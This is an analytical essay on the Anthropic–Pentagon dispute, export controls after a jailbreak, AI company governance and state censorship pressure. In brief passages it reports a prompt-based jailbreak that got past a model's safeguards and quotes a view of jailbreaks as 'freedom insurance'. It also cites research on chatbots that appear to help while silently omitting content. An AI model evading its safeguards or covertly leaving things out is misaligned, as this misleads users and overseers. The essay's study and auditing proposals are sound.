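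Michael gave examples of this uncertainty. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If a swarm of drones were approaching a ship, even a short call could take too long. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

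Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model could combine location records, purchases and social media posts into profiles of millions of people, which no team of analysts could do by hand. If the law does not forbid this, a clause permitting all lawful uses allows it. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

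A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. His statement helps both sides, because it suggests that Anthropic's bans would have barely restricted the military, but also that Anthropic was risking a great deal over uses the military did not want. The dispute makes more sense as a disagreement about who decides which uses are allowed when the law is unclear or changes.

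The Pentagon's democratic argument is serious, but it mainly justifies buying AI from another supplier. It does not explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll. Lin made a similar point in March when she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

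### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had based his designation on two laws that had to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the second law, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic.

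| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation | The designation under the 2018 law |
| First ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Left the designation in force on 8 April |
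| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by 2 to 1, 25 September |

Lin's March injunction left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to MeriTalk, the two rulings together meant that Anthropic could work for other federal agencies but not for the Pentagon, and that defence contractors could use Claude except in their Pentagon work.

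### Lin's ruling on retaliation

In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those measures. The government could still have defeated the claim by proving that it would have taken the same measures anyway.

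Lin relied heavily on the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". The only analysis supporting the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement. The timing is weaker evidence than she suggests, because the punishment also came on the day of the deadline, and Hegseth had threatened the designation over the contract term three days earlier. The insults are stronger evidence, and so is the breadth of the measures, because banning contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic did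 nothing to make military software safer.

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. According to Huamani's *Judge* (2026), government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the department to evaluate like physical hardware.

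That is a real difficulty, but the government conceded that it applies to every company's models. Lin also noted that officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, while claiming they could not trust its maker.

The judge ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government punished it. The government won on a few points, including Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

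The ruling did not make the Pentagon resume using Claude. A week later, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

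The main disagreement was over whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law covers suppliers who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, so Anthropic's motive did not matter.

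That reading made the Pentagon's case much easier to make. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. It said Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

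Henderson thought Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. A foreign spy agency that hides code in a router would be a clear example, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable.

Her objection is strong because, under the majority's reading, the law covers ordinary commercial disagreements. The majority's position does have a practical advantage. If a contractor builds a targeting system on Claude, Anthropic's restrictions could affect the military even though the military never bought Claude. The Pentagon therefore has some reason to control what its contractors use in military work, but it could do that through its contracts, without labelling an American company a security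 risk.

The two rulings are partly compatible because they concern different laws and because Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's much broader ban on business with Anthropic. But the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon acted and whether it had treated Anthropic fairly.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident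 forecast, but the disagreement between Lin and the majority gives the court another reason to rehear this one. The government has also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government punished Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists OpenAI's three red lines, which bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

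The contract nevertheless allows the military to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the kind of clause that Anthropic had refused. The limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes to these rules would not weaken the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The contract passages OpenAI has published cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but include no general statement that the current versions of the other rules will continue to apply.

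OpenAI's original surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims about it misleading at best. On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger language that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought by the government. The department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. These are substantial improvements, although the word "intentionally" leaves room for the military to collect information about Americans while pursuing someone else. The Intercept (2026) complained that the public had no proof that the limits would hold.

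OpenAI relies more on technology than Anthropic did. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and involves security-cleared staff in the work. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a violation than Anthropic, which could not see how the military used Claude.

The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI also makes its case against Anthropic harder to accept. When Michael warned in his memo of 2 March that Anthropic might change Claude's behaviour during a military operation, the department had just reached that agreement with OpenAI, which says it keeps full control over its safety software and can update it. Lin found that the Pentagon lost trust in Anthropic largely because of the company's public criticism, which weakens a possible reply that the department trusted OpenAI and not Anthropic.

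OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer all AI companies the same terms. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But by agreeing quickly to a deal of its own, OpenAI made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Claude. Hegseth had already told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Human Rights Watch had wanted common rules for internet companies in China to prevent competitors from weakening a company's refusal in this way.

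### The cost to Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related customers. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by several billion dollars. Anthropic made these forecasts in a lawsuit, so it had reason to emphasise the danger.

The losses Lin describes are much smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and some defence contractors looked for ways to stop using Claude. The Pentagon also cancelled its own contracts with the company.

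The government cited Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring as evidence that the label had done little harm. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures by then. The case therefore shows how much a refusal harms a company when a court intervenes within a month. Without the injunction, many contractors would probably have dropped Claude rather than risk their military business.

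### The export control order

On 12 June the government gave Anthropic a different kind of order, an export control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models it had just released. Fable 5 was available to the public, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions, was available to approved organisations. The directive applied to all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening.

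Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had used a series of prompts to make the model identify some security flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

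The government was right to care about a model that can find security flaws, since attackers could use it to break into computers. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, suspending Fable denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. The company called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access, but gave no date.

Anthropic went further than the directive's wording, since the government had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Masnick explains that Anthropic did not know which of its customers were foreign nationals, so it could not exclude only them. This fits the definition of over-compliance, although the cause was a lack of information about users rather than excessive caution.

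A company could obey such an order more precisely by checking every user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells AI developers to consider whether they need such controls. Nationality checks would keep a model available to more people, but they would also create records that governments could demand later.

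### Why Anthropic obeyed one demand and refused the other

The two demands differed most clearly in legal force. The Pentagon wanted a contract term, which a supplier can normally decline. The export directive, however, was a binding order, and violating export controls can be a crime. Anthropic did not openly defy a binding order in either dispute. In February it refused to sign a contract and then asked judges to overturn the government's punishment.

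The demands also differed in that the Pentagon's terms would have required Anthropic to supply Claude for uses it considered dangerous, while the June order only required it to withhold a product. Anthropic had already said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. It complained that the June order did not meet that standard, but it accepted that the state may stop a release.

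Anthropic may also have had tactical reasons, though nothing it has said confirms this. In June it was waiting for the D.C. Circuit's decision, and another public fight might have helped the Pentagon portray the company as hostile.

If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have faced a harder test, because it might have had to choose between its policy and a binding order to supply Claude for the two uses it had ruled out. He excluded Anthropic instead, so the company never had to decide whether to obey. Apple faced a similar choice in 2016, but the FBI got into the phone before a court could settle the matter.

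## Whether the record predicts what AI companies will do

The older cases suggest an argument about how AI companies will answer governments:

1. A technology company usually yields when a state's leverage over it exceeds what yielding would cost.
2. States have at least as much leverage over AI companies as they had over the older platforms.
3. Nothing in the governance or technology of AI companies offsets that leverage.
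4. So policy-level resistance by AI companies will usually fail where a state's leverage is high.

A company that yields can lose users, face employee protests and trouble with its home government, and have to do the engineering work needed to comply. The conclusion is only about what companies usually do, so a single refusal would not disprove it.

### Whether leverage explains the record

The first premise becomes circular if we infer a state's leverage from what the company did. We could then say that Google refused to censor in China in 2010 because China had too little leverage, and gave in over the Navalny app because Russia had enough, and no case could count against the premise. To avoid this, we have to estimate what a state could take from a company before we look at how the company responded.

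By that standard, the premise works best for specific threats with a deadline. Apple and Google resisted an order for four weeks, then complied within hours of the reported threats to their staff. The premise works less well for a company's general exposure. Meta and Google faced the same Turkish threat over user data, yet Meta was far more willing than Google to hand over the data.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is harder to reconcile with the premise, because the company later estimated that the punishment could cost it billions of dollars. A defender of the premise could reply that Anthropic expected the courts to help, or that it would have lost employees and customers by giving way. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody measured those losses beforehand, so the reply is close to the circular reasoning described above.

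The premise is therefore plausible for concrete threats but unproven as a general rule. The famous disputes are also a biased sample, so nobody can say how often the premise holds.

### Why AI companies may be more exposed

AI companies commit to paying for computing years before they know what their customers will spend. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure when it filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. That cash would cover about a sixth of the commitments, and the rest has to come from customers or new investors. Google had no comparable commitments when it gave up censored search in China.

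A company's need for capital gives a government more leverage when that government can influence a large part of the company's revenue or its next round of investment. Not every government has such a hold over Anthropic. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. Losing a country that provided 3 per cent of that would cost about $500 million a quarter, which would be painful, but a company with $131 billion could bear it for years.

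MGX, a fund linked to the United Arab Emirates state, owns some of OpenAI's shares. An investor can't normally take back what it has already paid for shares, so its leverage is greatest just before it decides whether to buy more. The older platforms rarely faced this kind of pressure.

Data centres abroad also expose AI companies to pressure from host states. A state could withdraw the operating licence, cut the power or seize the machines, and the company couldn't move a data centre out of the country as it could its employees.

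Government contracts are the last source of exposure, and a dispute over them could also hurt a company's private business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay buying its products or demand extra protection in their contracts.

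The second premise is well supported for the home state and for governments that supply capital or host data centres, but doubtful for many other host states. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially serve Russia or China, so those governments can take less from them than they could from Google and Apple.

### What a state would lose

A state that drives out an AI company also loses access to its models, and there are few replacements. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *Position* that a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, dominate the market. They see this as a danger, because a government that wants to control what AI tells people needs to press only a few companies. But this concentration could also help a company resist, since a ministry that relies on one of the best models can't easily find another as good.

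Refusal only works if competitors refuse too, which OpenAI did not do in the Pentagon dispute. But the government's interest in Anthropic's Mythos model suggests that a company with an unusually capable product keeps some bargaining power even during a dispute.

The export control order of June 2026 is a useful test of whether the government or Anthropic depended more on the other. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports the factual part of his argument. The company tested several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same security flaws.

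But Anthropic got its products back after making commitments that the government wanted, which fits the argument better than Cody's account suggests. It trained a new filter to block the technique that had worried officials. It also promised to give government partners expanded early access to some new models, to tell officials quickly about serious ways round its safeguards and to set aside computing power for joint research. Many of these are sensible security measures, and Anthropic says that some extend earlier work with the government.

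Similar models also weakened Anthropic's own position, because many of its customers could have switched to them if the suspension had lasted.

The June order also showed that an AI company can cut off access within hours. In principle, a company could threaten to do this to a host state, much as Facebook threatened to close its Thai office. A government whose officials use the model to process permits would have to take the threat seriously.

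This threat has two limits. A company can't cut off a model running on the customer's own machines, as Anthropic showed in court about the models the military had deployed. And foreign governments have now seen the US government order an American company to cut off foreigners, which gives them a reason to avoid depending on American companies.

Some governments will also accept very large losses to control information. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), a report for the research group Freedom House, describes how Iran kept most of its population off the internet for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked the country in February 2026. By May, providers were selling global internet access at five times the normal price to customers who agreed to surveillance.

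A state could divide access to AI in the same way, by buying a foreign company's model for ministries and favoured businesses while blocking the public chatbot. The AI company's bargaining power would then protect ordinary users only if the company made public access a condition of supplying the ministries.

### How open-weight models change the bargaining

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that other people can run and alter it on their own machines. A government can retrain such a model to follow its political line even if the developer refuses to cooperate.

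Open models also weaken the bargaining position of companies that keep their models private. Suppose a ministry wants a school chatbot that never criticises the president, and the best supplier refuses to provide one. If an open model is good enough for homework, the ministry loses little by using that instead. The supplier's threat to leave gives it leverage only to the extent that its model is better than the open one.

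Users can get around censorship with open models. An order to the developer doesn't affect copies people have already made, and technically skilled users can remove some of a model's restrictions. Ball and Hackemann explain that changes made in the later stages of training are relatively shallow, so further training can undo them. They also describe a view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", much like VPNs.

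But most people will use a large model through a website or an app rather than run one at home, and a state can pressure the operator. Ball and Hackemann note that in 2023 China blocked Hugging Face, a site where people download models. Apple's removal of VPN apps suggests that app stores would be another easy target.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, warns that an open model can also carry Chinese censorship to users in other countries, which it calls "censorship leakage". Someone in Brazil who uses an app built on DeepSeek may get an answer that suits the Chinese government, even though that government has no leverage over that person or perhaps even over the app's maker.

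Overall, open models probably help governments more than companies. They help users only if those users have the hardware and skill to run them, or can reach a host the state doesn't control.

### What trusts and mission clauses protect against

The strongest argument against the third premise is that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual governance structures that are supposed to stop investors from overriding their missions.

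Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect most of the board, and the seven co-founders will control most other votes through a single share.

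*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the equivalent facts for OpenAI, where a nonprofit appoints the whole board.

| Holder | Voting power | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| Anthropic's co-founders, through their special share | 50.1 per cent of most other votes | None from this share |
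| Owners of Anthropic's ordinary shares, including the public | The remaining 49.9 per cent | Yes |
| Amazon, Google and other partners of Anthropic | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | Appoints the whole board | 26 per cent of the stock |

These arrangements protect Anthropic from shareholder pressure. If Anthropic left a profitable country rather than censor Claude, investors could not vote out the board. They could sell their shares, and Amazon and Google could offer worse terms in their next deal, but none of them could order Anthropic to return.

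Anthropic's trust would lose no money from a costly refusal, but OpenAI's nonprofit would, because it owns a quarter of OpenAI. Anthropic's founders also have a financial stake. Each owns about 1.4 per cent of the company, based on figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Porcaro cites, that is roughly $20 billion each, or $4 billion after they give away the 80 per cent they have pledged.

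Founder control also predates AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta's stock but controls 61 per cent of the votes, according to Porcaro, and Google's founders and other leaders hold special shares that carry ten votes each. Both companies have still obeyed many takedown orders. Sergey Brin, who pushed for Google's refusal in China in 2010, later defended Dragonfly. Founder control lets a few people refuse censorship demands without asking investors, but those people can still choose to comply or change their minds later.

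The mission clauses leave directors the same freedom. Anthropic's stated purpose does not mention censorship, so its directors could use it to justify either obeying or resisting a censorship demand. They could argue that humanity benefits if Claude never lies about a ruler, or that millions of students are better off with a censored Claude than with none. Google made the latter argument about its search engine in 2006.

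Anthropic's arrangements can also change. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the co-founders can't agree, their share follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders, and that it disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining. Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Once the founders' share is gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups serving three-year terms (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report). That slows a hostile takeover, which again protects against investors.

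None of this stops a state from blocking a service, arresting an employee or cancelling a contract. The American government may also seize private property if it pays "just compensation", and Porcaro argues that concentrated control could make it easier to take over a company this way. To control an ordinary company, the government would have to buy at least half of the shares. At Anthropic it could try to seize only the trust's share and the founders' share, which control the company but have no claim on its profits. He thinks the compensation might be far below the company's full value.

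Porcaro accepts that this is speculative and doubts that it will happen soon. A court might demand approval from Congress or set a high price for control, and engineers might leave. But his distinction between owning a company and controlling it shows why protection from shareholders is not protection from the state. A host state has no power over shares in an American company, so it could not do the same, though it could seize a local subsidiary.

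Anthropic's mission might even attract pressure. The company told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Governance offsets one kind of government leverage, which is pressure through investors who want their money. It may have helped Anthropic refuse the Pentagon, although the founders already ran the company and might have refused anyway.

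### Why technology makes compliance easy

Apple could truthfully tell a court that it held no key to some of its users' data, but an AI company that runs its own chatbot can't truthfully say that it is unable to change the chatbot's answers.

Ball and Hackemann describe three points at which a company can censor a model. It can filter the text the model first learns from, which is very expensive but changes what the model knows. It can retrain a finished model, at a moderate to high cost. Or it can add hidden instructions and filters when people use the model, which costs little and takes effect immediately. The last method is the easiest to get round, but it may satisfy a government that mainly wants to keep most people from seeing awkward material.

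Anthropic had the new filter for Fable 5 ready within 18 days, which gives some idea of how quickly an AI company can add a restriction. The filter blocks the technique that worried officials in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests. It has a legitimate purpose and a fairly narrow target. A filter for criticism of a president would be harder to make accurate, but a nervous company could make it too broad.

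Some American chatbots might need less technical alteration to satisfy Chinese rules than many people assume. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested 20 models with questions in Chinese. Five of the 11 international models, including models in the Claude and GPT series, met the compliance threshold. This does not show that they repeat Chinese propaganda, because a model could do well partly by refusing things that most countries restrict. Only about half of the prompts that China's regulator wants models to refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according to a report that Ball and Hackemann cite.

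### Whether anyone would notice

A changed answer is harder to notice than a missing app. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that some models sometimes appeared to help while leaving parts out or replacing what the user had asked for with something else, rather than refusing openly. GPT-5 was the most likely to leave out the problematic sections.

This matters for the first premise, because a company has less reason to refuse a demand if it expects nobody to notice that it complied. Bad publicity was part of what hurt Yahoo after the Shi Tao case and Google during Dragonfly.

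But outsiders can test a chatbot more easily than they can inspect a platform's deletions, because they don't need the company's permission to ask it questions. The Oversight Board and the researchers who audited DeepSeek tested chatbots this way, much as GreatFire tested Apple's national app stores.

A count of refusals would miss answers that omit facts. To detect these, testers could list ten documented facts about a president's property, then ask a chatbot about the property 100 times from inside the country and 100 times from outside. If the answers mention eight of the facts on average abroad but only three locally, the chatbot is probably omitting facts for local users. Repeating the test every week would show when the gap appeared.

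The reply is good, but it has limits. Testers have to think of the right subject, and they need results from before the change. They may not have access to a version that a company supplies only to ministries or schools. They also can't tell from the answers whether a government asked for the change or the company made a mistake in training. Ball and Hackemann want standard tests that cover political subjects worldwide and do not depend on the company's cooperation. Such tests would make secret compliance riskier, but only in the countries and on the subjects that somebody pays to test.

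### Two readings of the record

One view is that technology companies resist censorship selectively and predictably, so AI companies will too. Ball and Hackemann roughly agree, treating Google's earlier censorship in China as a precedent and arguing that any AI company that wants the Chinese market must accept its rules. Tsai makes a similar prediction about one company, concluding that Apple defends privacy within limits but removes apps that governments dislike.

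Ball and Hackemann go further and suggest that companies may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone, to avoid the cost of separate versions. The record supports this less, since Google, Twitter and LinkedIn mostly hid material only in the country that objected, and a company can switch on a filter for one country at little cost.

The other reading, which combines separate points from several writers, is that AI is too different for the comparison to hold. Cody's argument about the export controls implies that a government can't easily hold back a capability that several suppliers offer. Porcaro's argument implies that a state might take control of an AI company instead of bargaining with it, which no government did to Google or Apple. Ball and Hackemann mention the objection that governments can ban foreign models, in which case the company never has to decide whether to comply.

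Some censorship in AI involves no decision, which is the best point for this second reading. Ball and Hackemann cite research that found Western models give censored answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available for training. The record shows how managers responded to orders, so it can't predict censorship that happens without one.

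The first reading is still the better guide when a government gives an AI company an order and can punish it for refusing. People at the company decide how to respond, and they have the same reasons to worry about colleagues, revenue and courts as managers at the older companies did. The comparison is much weaker for a dispute between a company and its home government over a model the government needs, because the older cases include nothing quite like it.

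### An order to protect a president's finances

Suppose a large country provides 3 per cent of an AI company's revenue. The country's regulator orders the company, in writing, to stop its chatbot from discussing how the president became rich. The company has 14 days to comply before the state blocks the chatbot. The order fails the human rights test, and the company could obey by adding a filter that applies only in that country.

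The revenue at stake is the same in each version below, so the predictions depend on whether the company has employees in the country and whether independent courts can overturn the order.

| Employees in the country | Independent courts | Most likely answer | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Adds the filter by the deadline | Apple and Google in Russia, 2021 |
| Yes | Yes | Adds the filter and sues | X in India, 2025 |
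| No | Yes | Refuses at first, but gives in if a block costs it many users | X in Brazil, 2024 |
| No | No | Refuses and accepts a block | Telegram in Russia, 2018 |

The first prediction is the most likely to hold because officials can threaten a named employee, no judge can help, and the filter is cheap and hard to notice. Where courts are independent, the company can object more safely in court. But it will probably obey while the case continues, because open disobedience could annoy the judges, as it did when Twitter went to court in India.

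If a company has no local employees, the state can threaten only its business. This makes the last two predictions weaker, because they depend on how much the managers care about 3 per cent of revenue. Wikipedia held out in Turkey for almost three years, while YouTube gave in to regain access. An AI company with large bills to pay is more like YouTube. If a rival chatbot stayed available and took its users, even a company without staff in the country might add the filter within weeks.

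Where the data is stored makes little difference to the first order, because the company can add the filter from anywhere. It matters much more if the regulator then asks which users had asked about the president's money. If the conversations are on a local server that employees there can open, a company in the first row would probably hand over the names, as Yahoo did. If only headquarters can open them, the company could add the filter and still refuse to identify anyone. Microsoft did much the same in China when it censored search results but kept Hotmail data abroad. If a local partner runs the chatbot in its own data centre, the police may go to the partner, and the company might never hear about the request.

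Researchers could test these predictions by collecting orders that match the first row before they know how the companies responded, then testing the chatbots from inside the country for a year. If more than half of the companies refused and their chatbots' answers stayed the same, the argument would be wrong about what usually happens. If companies without local staff gave in as quickly as those with staff, the threat to employees would explain little.

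An even better test would be a government giving every chatbot company the same order on the same day, as Turkey did with the large platforms when it told them all to appoint representatives. If Anthropic and OpenAI held out for months while companies with ordinary boards gave in, that would be good evidence against the third premise.
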